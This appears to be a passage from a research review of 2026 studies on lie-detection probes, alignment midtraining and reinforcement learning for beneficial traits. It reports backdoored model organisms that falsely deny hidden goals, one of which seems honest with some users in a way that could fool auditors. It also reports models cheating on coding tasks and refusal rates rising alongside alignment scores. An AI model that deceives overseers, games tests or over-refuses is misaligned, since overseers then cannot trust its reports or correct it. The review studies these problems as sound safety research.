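*Telling FIBS* tested larger probes on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms from this study and one new organism. The median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe on the full set of organisms. The gender models were still fairly hard for the probes (0.81 and 0.83), and AUROC on the math model was only 0.63.

The new probes were trained on about 163,000 transcripts in 28 families, read several layers and many tokens at once, and compute their score by comparing the model's states after "yes" and after "no". Any of these changes could account for the improvement. The training data are a strong candidate, since *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies training data composition as the biggest difference among eight earlier probes, including Did-You-Lie. Training the old single-layer probe on the new transcripts would show how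 much of the gain comes from the data alone. The circularity also remains, because the researchers kept only lies that a judge had flagged after reading the reasoning.

Two of the organisms show why researchers have to verify a belief in the situation where the model lies. The math model passed its check on new problems, but it may not believe that its denials are false. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behavior into the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The model's behavior on math problems had shown little about what it believed when asked about that behavior.

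The new organism promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe detected the false denials almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When a free user asked the same model, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a 2% false positive rate the probe caught 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that in conversations with free users, the model plays a character who has no such goal. If so, an auditor who talks to that character could get an honest denial from a model that misbehaves in other conversations.

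### Alignment midtraining

Researchers can follow alignment training across the steps in the same way, measuring how often the model behaves well instead of a detection score. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of text, and post-training. Some developers hope that a model that reads about well-behaved AI during midtraining will behave well later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported such effects and found that much of the benefit came from documents added late in training.

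OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the method on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the aligned action, another on 230,000 in which they chose the misaligned one, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could have hidden the effect.

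| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near the documents | Multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems | Clear differences in the expected order |
| Further away | Seven tests in chat | Similar scores for the good and bad documents on five, and one exception in each direction |
| Furthest away | Agent tasks that tempt the model to cheat or act covertly | No significant difference on average |

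Even among the multiple-choice questions, the gap was smaller for textbook questions than for those used as seeds for the documents, so the effect began to shrink before the format changed.

In chat, the model trained on either kind of document was at least as well aligned as the version without midtraining. On one broad test of concern for human welfare, the bad documents helped more than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehavior might make the issue more salient, so that the model learns good behavior faster in later training. The experiment can't test this because it has no version trained on 230,000 documents about something else. If that version improved just as much, the subject of the documents wouldn't matter.

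The steps also differ in several ways at once. From the quiz to the agent tasks, the subject changes from fictional AI systems to ordinary work, the format changes from choosing an option to taking actions, and the scoring changes too. OpenAI could turn the quiz scenarios into agent tasks, keeping the same temptation but replacing options A and B with real tools. If the difference between the versions disappeared in these tasks, the change of format would be the cause, and if it remained, the change of subject would be the more likely cause.

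### What overrides midtraining

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) changes fewer things at a time and includes a control model trained on unrelated text. The models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some were first trained on text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost lead to the same choice, and tested on cases in which they lead to different choices.

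The documents had a large effect at first. One model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of the test cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. In interviews, however, this model talked about the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

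Two other findings fit OpenAI's results. In one experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The same base model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had read unrelated text. Without the unrelated-text control, all of the 53% might have looked like an effect of reading about the charter. In another experiment, the researchers replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and the charter model's lead over the control shrank from 34 points to 8.

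OpenAI's model also went through a lot of reinforcement learning after midtraining, which could be one reason the effect had faded by the chat and agent tests. But this is a guess, because the results come from an invented task and mostly from a single training run per condition.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial behavior

Another OpenAI team got much better results with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains, including health and law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The team replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The baseline model had the same amount of training, all on the standard data.

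The trained model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests (83%), by 9.1 points on average over all of them. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests use data from real ChatGPT conversations, which makes it possible to sort the results by realism:

| Tests | Number | Improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
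| New conversations testing the trained traits | 7 | 7 | 20.1 points |
| Outside tests without production data | 37 | 30 | About 11.5 points |
| Outside tests with production data | 16 | 14 | 3.6 points |

(The middle row follows from the paper's totals.)

About the same share of tests improved in both groups of outside tests, but the average gain is only about a third as large on the more realistic ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite the production tests as evidence that the model hasn't merely learned to recognize tests, and the consistent direction of the results supports this. The gain could be smaller because part of the improvement depends on artificial prompts, or because the production tests cover other faults or leave less room for improvement. Testing the same fault with both synthetic and production prompts would help separate these explanations.

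The study's controls are unusually good. To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the rewards, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas the main method improved seven. They also trained a model only on beneficial behavior in health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score on coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Overlap between training and test topics can't easily explain these gains.

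Refusals account for some of the gains. On the alignment tests, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. The researchers therefore also compared the models on questions that neither refused, and found an average gain of 11 points over 20 tests. But seven of those tests measure the traits that were trained. On the other 13, the gain averaged about 6 points and varied a lot between tests. The score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose by 22 points, while the scores on a scheming test and a test of deception in written reasoning changed by only 0.2 and −0.3 points. On those two tests, any overall improvement seems to come mainly from refusing more often. Refusing may be the right response to some of the prompts, but it doesn't show that the model is more honest when it answers.

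A further experiment tested whether the good behavior lasts through fine-tuning on bad medical advice. A general alignment score fell by 0.08 for the trained model and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But this time the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make behavior harder to change. Fine-tuning the baseline that had equal training on the same bad advice would settle whether the beneficial traits matter.

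The outside tests also weren't strictly held out. Before training anything, the team studied how OpenAI's models scored on 33 alignment tests, so it already knew many of the tests. Nothing suggests that it tuned the method to them, but a few private tests from another organization would make the result more convincing.

### Why the two methods gave different results

Both OpenAI teams used scheming tests and coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. The beneficial training changed the scores on such coding tasks a lot, so it's unlikely that midtraining failed there only because the tests can't detect improvement. But the models and test versions differed, so the comparison is rough.

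The methods differ in at least three ways that could matter. In midtraining, the model read about AI systems making choices, while in reinforcement learning it practiced and was rewarded for good answers. The midtraining documents were mostly about AI safety, while the reinforcement learning conversations covered ordinary subjects in the same format as many of the tests. Midtraining was also followed by a long stage of other training that could have overridden its effects, while the beneficial conversations were part of the final stage before the tests.

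Timing would be the easiest difference to test. The researchers could take the model trained on beneficial conversations, continue with standard reinforcement learning alone, and repeat the outside tests at several points, comparing it with a baseline that gets the same total training. If the lead of 9.1 points shrank toward zero, midtraining may have looked weak largely because so much training followed it. If the lead held, the practice or the subject matter would be a better explanation, and the researchers could distinguish between those two by rewriting the same conversations as documents for midtraining.
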